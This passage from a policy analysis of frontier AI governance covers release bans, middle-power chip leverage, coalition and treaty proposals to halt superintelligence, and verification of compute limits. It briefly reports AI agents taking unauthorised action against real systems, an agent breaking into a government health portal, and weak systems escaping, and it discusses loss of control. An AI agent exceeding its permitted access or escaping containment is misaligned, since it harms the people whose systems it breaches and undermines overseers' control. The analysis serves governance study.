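A law could also cover research instead of one stage of training. Amodei proposes that Congress make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The group generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Even under these assumptions, the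 delay is shorter than the American lead, so the United States could probably adopt such a rule without falling behind.

Amodei would also let the government block the training, internal use or release of a model if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports this but would prefer to cap directly the computing power that companies use for AI research, because nobody can yet reliably measure whether a particular model is safe. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for an American ban alongside an international one, whose members would use sanctions and export controls against anyone who tried to build superintelligence outside it.

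All of these are proposals. Of the American rules now in force, none limits how fast a company may develop AI.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models weaken national rules on release much more than rules on development. The Commerce Department could switch off Fable 5 because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. In mid-June, while Fable 5 was off, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2 for anyone to download, and no American order could have recalled it. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

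Chinese open-weight models are already common in American products. Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for customer service. National Law Review reports that people have downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times, and that about 40% of new modified models on Hugging Face are based on them. The shutdown in June gave foreign customers another reason to choose these models. At a summit that month, President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if Washington could turn their models off overnight.

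An American restriction on release therefore delays the spread of a dangerous ability for a limited time. If open-weight Chinese models are six to eight months behind, an ability that the United States withholds in June could be available for download between December and February. Software companies can still use those months to find and repair weaknesses with the restricted model before attackers have anything as good. The same delay helps less against biological attacks, because defences against them take much longer to build.

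The United States could ban American companies from using Chinese models, but criminals would ignore the ban and it would not apply abroad. A limit on American AI training would have a wider effect, because it would probably also slow the Chinese developers that copy American models.

Beijing could reduce this risk more directly by forbidding its companies to publish the parameters of their most capable models. The export controls it proposed in October would not do this. They exempt technology already public through open-source releases and provide for simpler licences for new releases.

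## Can countries without frontier developers gain leverage together?

Neither the United States nor China limits how fast its companies may develop AI, and most other governments, acting alone, are too small to set terms for those companies. Middle powers, meaning countries or blocs with economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier developer, might have more leverage as a group. Together they have hundreds of millions of customers, several government institutes that test AI, and most of the factories that make AI chips.

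### The September Call

In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, recruited other leaders for a joint appeal. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed within ten minutes, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. The leaders published their text on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly in New York. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

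- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release, and independent evaluators should have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
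- UN members should explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, help states check that others comply (verification), and convene them when AI crosses a capability threshold.

The 22 names on the official list are the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including two from Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Some news reports counted 21 or 22 countries. Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates are on the list. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India are not. South Korea and Taiwan, which make most of the world's AI chips and their memory, are also missing.

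The appeal has no legal force. It does not create an agency, set thresholds or start a testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains. The leaders also did not ask anyone to slow down. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he supported the appeal because AI's risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

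The day after publication, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. Stubb had expected resistance. He told Politico that he would prefer an agency like the IAEA within the UN, but wants to keep other forms open so that nobody rejects the idea just because the UN would run it. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports that Støre hopes the G7 and the G20, two smaller groups of large economies, will take up the idea. The United Kingdom holds the next G20 presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI.

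The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a treaty would take years to negotiate while companies carry on as before. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that European and American authorities could already act by enforcing the EU's AI law and existing laws against hacking. The EU does have powers over frontier models that it has not yet used. But enforcing European law would help Kenya or Singapore only if developers changed their models worldwide.

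A smaller group met in Paris on 9 November at President Macron's invitation. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the September appeal among the efforts it builds on, and commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, also signed and promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

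Fewer governments back the Paris declaration than the September appeal, but its backers include four companies that can carry out what they promise. It probably adds little, because those companies had already signed the EU's more detailed Code of Practice. It also sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, says it lacks teeth.

### What these governments require at home

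Few of the governments asking for mandatory tests have made them mandatory. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions on general-purpose AI in 20 jurisdictions were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the 85 binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions had none in force.

The gap is widest for testing. Of 136 provisions on evaluating AI or checking claims about it, six are in binding law. According to the paper's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. But its detailed findings count an article of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision for the company that built the model, so South Korea may be a partial exception. Ninety of the 136 provisions let companies or agencies test their own systems.

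The sample includes seven of the countries that signed the September appeal: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the UAE. Only Germany legally requires developers to test, and it does so through EU law. Canada, South Africa and the UAE asked governments to share reports of serious incidents, but none of the three requires anyone in its own country to report one. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in South African policy on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting, the four areas they examined.

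The governments would also have to agree on which models to cover. South Korea's compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations would face the EU's strictest duties but none of South Korea's. The EU and South Korea could bring their compute thresholds closer together, but most of the other governments describe the AI they cover in words, or by what it produces, such as text or images.

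Agreeing on what counts as a pass would be even harder, because most provisions name a type of test without setting a standard. Only two, one European and one British, provide for testing how much a model adds to what a person could already do, which is the central question about biological weapons. Four provide for testing whether people can stop or override a system, and three of those are from the Australian state of New South Wales.

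These countries are better prepared to test models than to act on the results. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar body, but none of these bodies can force a developer to change a model. The UK's institute examines models that companies choose to submit. In July 2026 it disclosed 19 cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people, but it could not order a remedy.

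Middle powers could probably agree on common test methods within a year or two, because their institutes already work together. A common legal duty would take longer, since most of them would first have to pass a law. In the meantime, they could use the EU's powers indirectly. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could keep a database of serious incidents, sorted by the categories in the EU's Code, and share it with the AI Office. The AI Office could act only on models sold in Europe, which include most leading American models.

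Companies may treat official guidance as binding even when it isn't law. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take ministry guidance as an order. Banks in the UAE treat central bank guidance similarly because their licences depend on it. This pressure works on companies that sell or use AI locally, but it has much less effect on how a developer in California trains a model.

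### Who makes AI chips, and what could they withhold?

Some middle powers have more direct leverage over frontier developers, who cannot expand without their goods. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on silicon. The German company Zeiss makes their mirrors. In Taiwan, TSMC uses the machines to make nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that feed it data quickly enough to keep it busy. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest. Japanese companies are the leading suppliers of several chipmaking materials, including the light-sensitive coating called photoresist.

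Withholding these goods would take effect at very different speeds. The table gives rough estimates, since nobody has tried this against the whole industry.

| Withheld | Main suppliers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | ASML | Chipmakers could not expand, but output would hold up for a year or more |
| Servicing and spare parts for EUV machines | ASML | Existing factories would lose output within weeks or months |
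| Finished AI processors | TSMC | New data centres would run short within a few months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | Processor production would fall once stocks ran out |
| Photoresist and silicon wafers | Several Japanese companies | Factories would slow down as stocks ran out, unless they found other suppliers |

Buyers can sometimes find other suppliers. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea during a political dispute. Korean chipmakers kept their factories running by drawing on their stocks, buying from elsewhere and helping domestic producers expand. Nobody could replace ASML's EUV machines as quickly.

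Even if all chip deliveries stopped, developers would keep the chips they already have. Suppose a developer's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each triple every year, so its effective computing power grows ninefold. Without new chips, only the algorithms would improve, and the developer would need two years to make the progress it used to make in one. The slowdown could be larger, because researchers need chips to discover better algorithms. Cutting chip supplies could therefore slow frontier development far more than Anthropic's six-week delay, but would not stop development.

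The United States also controls parts of this supply chain. American companies design most AI processors, write the software used to design them and make many of the machines that etch and coat silicon. The light source in ASML's machines comes from its subsidiary in San Diego. American export rules cover some equipment made abroad with American technology, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes. If the Netherlands stopped supplying American chipmakers, Washington could stop ASML from building machines for anyone.

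### What chip controls have done to China

The best evidence on denying a country chips comes from the American controls on China. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, declined to let ASML ship an EUV machine to China, and ASML has never sold one there. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI processors and chipmaking equipment to Chinese buyers. The Netherlands and Japan added their own equipment controls in 2023.

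Companies soon found ways around the rules. Nvidia designed slower processors that stayed just under the American limits, and the US government lowered the limits a year later. Smugglers bought chips through companies in third countries. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The wide range shows how little the authorities know about where chips go after they leave the factory.

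American policy has also wavered. In April 2025 the government required licences to export Nvidia's H20, a processor made for the Chinese market, but within months it agreed to allow sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. The Commerce Department began considering such sales case by case in January 2026. By then Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, because it wanted them to use Chinese chips.

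The controls have slowed China but not stopped it. The founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. China has far less AI computing capacity than the United States, though American companies have also invested far more. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind, partly because their developers can copy others. China's chipmaking is also advancing. In 2023 Huawei sold a phone with a fairly advanced processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made without EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, although it had not yet produced working chips.

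A coalition of middle powers would be in a weaker position than Washington was. The United States had the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan and could threaten foreign companies with the loss of American technology. A coalition acting against both superpowers would have neither advantage. But American developers are more exposed to a sudden cut in chip supply, because they rely on a steady flow of new chips from Taiwan and have not spent years preparing to do without them.

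That exposure creates a political problem. China already has trouble getting the best chips, so cutting off both countries would slow the United States more and narrow its lead. American leaders would probably see the measure as helping China, whatever its purpose.

### An agreement that does not wait for the superpowers

Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, have proposed that middle powers use this kind of leverage to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They reason that a country without a frontier developer cannot win the race. It can ally with a superpower, but must then hope that the winner controls its AI and respects the independence of weaker allies. They argue that such countries would be safer if they stopped the race, even against the superpowers' wishes.

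Their agreement would work in stages:

1. Countries would sign without taking any action at first. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people.
2. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-parties and imports of AI services from them. A country could escape these restrictions by joining and accepting checks on its AI research.
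3. If a non-party carried out increasingly dangerous research, members would respond with tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.
4. In the most extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves by force.

Members would agree in advance which research triggers which penalty, and would impose the penalties together. A superpower would then know the limits, and any retaliation would be spread across the whole group. As membership grew, the disadvantages of staying out would grow too. The hope is that, at some point, each superpower would see that it could badly weaken the other by joining first.

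The starting threshold and trade restrictions resemble those of the Montreal Protocol, but the United States supported the ozone treaty from the beginning. Here the United States and China would be outside the coalition, and together they produce more than 40% of the world's output. A coalition that had just reached 20% would be trying to isolate economies at least twice its size.

The threshold is also difficult to reach without a very populous member. The 20 countries on the September list have roughly 15% of world output but about 6% of the population. The EU and India would together meet both conditions, though India did not sign even a non-binding appeal. The threshold does not require any member to make chips. An agreement between the EU and India would cover ASML, but not TSMC or the main memory companies.

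The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, also thinks a ban on superintelligence could work without worldwide adoption. The team argues that a coalition could detect and deter violations if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have a large share of the factories, but American companies run most of the cloud. MIRI's argument therefore supports a coalition that includes the United States more than one formed against it.

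### Retaliation, defection and protection

Brookings expects the United States to react even to much milder cooperation, in which middle powers would only pool money and data to become less dependent. Washington could attach conditions to sales of Nvidia processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips or use its security relationships to discourage countries from taking part. Japan's national project to build AI for robots, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. In June 2026 Washington barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, so losing access to American AI is a realistic threat.

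Many chip suppliers already belong to an American-led group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the AI supply chain. Japan, South Korea and the EU are among its 24 members. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter stating that members could not also join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was apparently aimed at an AI organisation that China launched in July, but its wording could also cover a middle-power agreement. It is unclear whether Washington sent the letter.

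Pressure on a single country can work quickly. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory there, carmakers in several countries began to run short of chips within weeks, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. That dispute was over one company and its cheap components. A ban on supplying American AI developers would hurt the supplier more, since TSMC earns most of its revenue from customers in North America.

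Leicht, who criticizes using European market access to influence American developers, calls the Conjecture and ControlAI plan admirably honest about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but he thinks no government would accept it. Member countries would have no way to back down gradually once a confrontation began, and each would gain a great deal by leaving the others to face the superpower. Because the members would differ in their politics and interests, Washington or Beijing could offer each a separate deal.

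A member could be strongly tempted to leave. Suppose, using invented figures, that American retaliation would cost it $30 billion and that Washington offers it $10 billion in benefits to quit. Staying then costs $40 billion. If its membership raises the plan's chance of success by one percentage point, the country should stay only if it values success at more than $4 trillion, about three times the yearly output of the Netherlands.

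One of the plan's authors accepts that this is a serious problem and has suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. In the example, a $40 billion penalty would remove the gain from leaving. But governments would also consider that penalty before joining, so members could be less likely to leave but the coalition much smaller. The same author thinks the plan ultimately depends on members being convinced of the danger. A government that expects superintelligence to end its country's independence or kill its people will value the plan's success at far more than $4 trillion and will be hard to bribe.

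Governments have not shown that much conviction. The September leaders wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and asked for tests and reports. Many of their countries would also find it hard to confront the United States because they rely on it for protection. The problem is worst for the countries with the most valuable chip industries. Taiwan depends on American weapons, and probably on American forces, to deter a Chinese invasion. South Korea and Japan host tens of thousands of American troops and have nuclear-armed neighbours. The Netherlands and Germany rely on NATO at a time of war in Ukraine.

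American or Chinese leaders may also accept enormous economic losses to get superintelligence if they believe it is only a few years away and will give them a decisive advantage. The plan largely concedes this, but argues that sanctions could slow the superpowers' projects and give members time to prepare stronger measures, including military ones. It also argues that the coalition should form early so that it never needs those measures.

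The military stage is the least convincing part. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, and governments disagree about how far it covers attacks that have not yet happened. Treating AI research as an armed attack would stretch the right a long way. Members would also have to know what was happening inside a foreign data centre, which outsiders can rarely tell. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, while most middle powers do not, so a threat to attack American or Chinese data centres would either lack credibility or risk nuclear war.

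### Adopting AI and preparing for harm

Leicht would rather middle powers put their effort into things they can control. In their February 2026 paper, *The Race Worth Winning*, he and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adapting their governments and economies to frontier AI that others build.

The summary published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, leaves several hard questions open. It does not settle how a country can secure lasting access to foreign models, reshape its public sector to use them, and find a position in the AI economy that others cannot easily replace. It also leaves open how a country can support its citizens if income moves from their wages to the owners of AI companies abroad, which its government may be unable to tax.

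Spending figures support their view that middle powers cannot win the race to build frontier models. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. The EU is offering up to €10 billion of public money through its latest programme for large AI computing centres, and hopes to attract €20 billion from investors.

Adopting AI well does not by itself reduce catastrophic risk, so Leicht's argument about resilience is more relevant here. He expects criminals and terrorists to target rich middle powers early because the governments of these countries have paid less attention to AI. He wants these governments to speed up work on defensive technology before dangerous capabilities spread, and he thinks Europe's rearmament offers a political opening for this. A government could, for instance, use AI to find weaknesses in hospital and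 power-grid software, or pay for faster vaccine production.

Unlike rules for developers, defences of this kind work no matter who built the model. A hospital that has repaired its software is safer from an American model, a Chinese open-weight model and a secret military one. These defences also do not require anyone's consent or provoke retaliation. Schwab and colleagues found that most middle-power rules already concern how people use AI, so these governments have moved some way towards what Leicht recommends.

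Resilience does much less against loss of control. Better security might contain a weak system that escaped, as in the incidents of July 2026. If a future system could outwit the best defenders, preparation would not make Denmark much safer. This is the main reason Conjecture and ControlAI want to stop development itself. Leicht answers that middle powers cannot stop it, and that trying uses up the credibility and the few experts they need for work that would succeed.

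Leicht and Brookings both recognise the leverage that chips provide. Leicht calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", but he thinks countries might do so anyway if AI ruined their economies or left them feeling threatened. He counts this among the dangers of a badly managed transition. He also accepts that middle powers might one day influence frontier development if they first became strong enough. Brookings agrees that these countries should not use their chip industries as a threat, and hopes that mutual dependence will make both sides more careful.

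Brookings proposes that middle powers buy AI jointly for public services, which could give them modest leverage over developers. Japan already requires testing of the generative AI its government buys, and another check after a major update to the model. Governments buying together could put similar conditions in their contracts and also ask for incident reports, without passing a new law or threatening anyone's chip supply. A developer would refuse terms that cost it more than the contracts were worth, so joint buying might obtain test results and early warnings of accidents but would be unlikely to slow development.

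## What would bring the United States and China under common rules?

Middle powers can ask for tests and reports, but a limit on frontier development would need the consent of the United States and China, which host it. In 1946, the United States offered to put atomic energy, a technology in which it led, under international control, and the Soviet Union refused.

### What the Soviet Union turned down in 1946

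Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the offer to a UN commission in June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. An international authority would control uranium and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties that no government could veto. Once the system was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

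The Soviet Union disliked the order of these steps. It would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project early on, while the United States would have kept its bombs until the last step and would always have known how to make more. The Americans and their allies could also have outvoted it in the new authority. Moscow proposed the reverse order, banning and destroying the bomb before setting up controls, which would have left Washington relying on a promise. The commission endorsed the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three years later.

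Hatz reports two explanations for the failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. If they are right, even a fairer plan might have failed. They also point out that between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb made leaders seriously consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

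An AI agreement would face the same problem with the order of concessions. If both countries stopped advancing now, the United States would keep its lead in models and chips, and China would be promising not to catch up. If Washington lifted its export controls first, it would give up its main advantage before it knew whether China was complying. Each country would probably have to make concessions at every stage.

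### Has AI made both sides vulnerable?

Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. Finke argues that leaders' strong fear of nuclear war also led governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have thought too expensive or intrusive. He cites a report that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher.

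By the late 1960s, neither superpower could escape destruction by building more warheads than the other. The United States and China do not yet seem to have reached that point with AI. An accident in one country can already do harm in another. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. But both governments still see safety in being ahead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

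Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, think rivals could also be vulnerable because each could sabotage the other's data centres, so neither could count on finishing a bid for AI dominance. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. For it to work, each side would need to know roughly how far the other had got, which is hard to tell from outside, and to trust that an attack on a data centre would not start a war.

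Boudreaux and colleagues do not expect broad agreement until the major powers share an idea of "AI stability" and see the benefits of joint restraint. The leaders' public statements fall short of this. In November Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and Trump described it as "almost completely good" but in need of watching. Neither said that the race was a danger to his country.

The NPT may also be a misleading guide to how much agreement is possible, because it mainly restrained countries other than the superpowers. Under an equivalent deal on AI, the United States and China would keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and other governments. They could agree to that without either giving up its competitive position. But China would have to stop its companies from publishing their most capable models, and the deal would not slow frontier development in either country.

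### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent, who led the American side, wanted to work out how to handle runaway AI agents and non-state attackers. He also said that AI companies could slow down whenever they liked.

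Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement to continue the talks as the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI, not only AI that surpasses people. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes almost identical statements from the two governments, which said they would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again by the end of November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

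Bessent later said the next round would also cover sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

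The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep people involved in any major military operation that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the meeting contains this promise. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* adds that China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Xi and President Biden made a similar agreement in 2024, that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

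Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would be held on 27 November. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a result, and it was unclear whether the meeting had happened. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. So far their talks have not produced a public rule that any AI developer has to follow.

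The dispute over chips makes progress harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, who thinks AI safety talks have become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She says Beijing sees infighting in Washington and does not know whom it can talk to. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

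The two militaries talk more regularly. They held crisis-communication talks in Washington in early November and met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that even their memorandum on preventing accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it. Rules for AI would involve far more of what each country wants to keep secret.

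### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's technical governance team describe what a complete agreement could look like. Their proposal would halt the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing models. They think the roughly 10% chance of human extinction that many experts estimate is reason enough for a halt, but they accept that governments do not yet have the political will for one.

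Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China run the agreement through an executive council, kept small so that it can change the rules quickly. The council could admit other powerful states later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

The limits on training depend on compute:

- Anyone could carry out a training run of fewer than 10²² operations without permission.
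- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- The agreement would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations.

The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, was trained with about four times the compute the agreement would allow.

Members would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the realistic speed used earlier, they would need about five years to complete 10²⁴ operations, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could not easily carry out a banned run. But the same cluster could complete 10²² operations in under three weeks, so inspectors could miss some of the smaller runs that need approval.

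These limits would not last if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, work that once took 16 chips five years would take the same chips a little over two months. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better general-purpose AI, with exceptions for narrower uses such as self-driving cars. This is probably the most controversial part of the agreement, and Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

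Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and on the equipment to make them. If one of them worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then use other means to disrupt the project. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues think pressure on outsiders is essential because they estimate that if the United States and China paused without restraining anyone else, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

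The proposal avoids one fault of the Baruch Plan, because the leading country would give up the most. The ban on training applies equally to both sides, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead. That makes the agreement easier for China to accept but harder for Washington to approve. The United States would still have more chips for running existing models. Other countries might object that two governments had taken control of everyone's AI research, much as some objected to the nuclear powers' privileges under the NPT.

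### What inspectors could check now

Scher and colleagues think governments could start with methods they already have, but some of these are slow, expensive or intrusive. The table combines their account with the one in *The Closing Window* (2026), by their MIRI colleague Barnett.

| What to check | Methods available now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where existing chips are | Sales records, power use, intelligence, tip-offs and inspections | A reliable way to find smuggled chips |
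| Where new chips go | Monitoring the few factories that make advanced chips | Little, while production stays concentrated |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors inside data centres, or switching the chips off | Tamper-resistant devices that can tell training from ordinary use |
| Whether banned research continues | Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | Access to secret government projects |
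| Whether a country has deleted a dangerous model | No reliable method | Proof that no copies remain |

The biggest gap is in checking what chips are doing. Inspectors would have to look inside a data centre to tell training from ordinary use, and the owner will not want them to see its code or its customers' data. Devices attached to the chips could one day report whether the work was permitted without revealing anything else. Until both sides trust such devices, inspectors would need continuing physical access. Barnett's last resort is to disconnect the chips and let inspectors from the rival country confirm that the chips have no power. That needs no new technology, but the owner would lose all income from them.

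Governments could not rely on each other to register chips voluntarily. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding some, much as Iraq hid its weapons programme from nuclear inspectors. Military data centres would be especially difficult, because even a country with no secret training project would have to prove this to its rival and might have to open sensitive sites to do so.

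Researchers would be easier to watch in one respect, because few people can advance the frontier of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that there are thousands or tens of thousands of them. If a government moved many of them into a secret programme, someone might notice their absence. This check would be much weaker if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Sharing safety methods also requires trust. Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz, Ding found that countries could share complex safety technology only if they worked closely together and trusted each other, since each risked revealing secrets. The plan to exchange methods for testing AI could face the same problem, because a detailed test for cyberattack skills also reveals what its designers know about cyberattacks.

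### Why four months' notice?

A government is more likely to join an agreement if it can leave when circumstances change. Finke considers how members could leave a treaty that caps training compute, assuming that NATO countries and China have joined but some weaker AI powers have not.

Finke worries that a country outside the treaty could suddenly get enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre for them. To let members leave in time to stay ahead, Finke recommends a notice period of four months, the record time for building a frontier data centre. If the outsider started building on 1 January and finished on 1 May, a member that gave notice on 1 January would be free to train on the day the outsider was ready. With a year's notice, it would have to wait another eight months.

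Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. In a sample of 86 agreements that Finke cites, about 28% had shorter notice periods, and the NPT requires three months. Finke warns that the right period would change if construction got faster or if members could reliably monitor chips in countries outside the treaty.

The calculation works less well if the country that leaves is the United States or China. Both already have large data centres, and Scher and colleagues would let them keep their chips. Once the four-month notice period ended, either could begin a banned training run without building anything. The other members would have only those four months and the length of the run to respond, a weakness Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could force a country to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but everyone would also lose the use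 of today's AI.

Finke also asks when the limit should end if the treaty succeeds. None of the earlier treaties in the paper sets conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out what would make further development safe. A panel of experts could make that judgement, but governments might resent giving it so much power. If the treaty simply expired on a fixed date, developers could prepare to sprint that day.

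### Would it be easier to agree later?

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He sorts the possible causes by how hard they would be to undo. A government that refuses inspections today could change its mind next year. Chips that had spread to many countries would be difficult to recover, and it would be almost impossible to suppress a better algorithm once it was widely known or to recall a dangerous model after its release.

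Better algorithms can quickly make inspection harder. Estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from a factor of three to a factor of 60. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, a developer could train its equivalent on about 1,200 chips in four years at the slower rate, or on 28 chips in two years at the faster one. Inspectors who can watch a building with 100,000 chips could hardly watch every office with 28.

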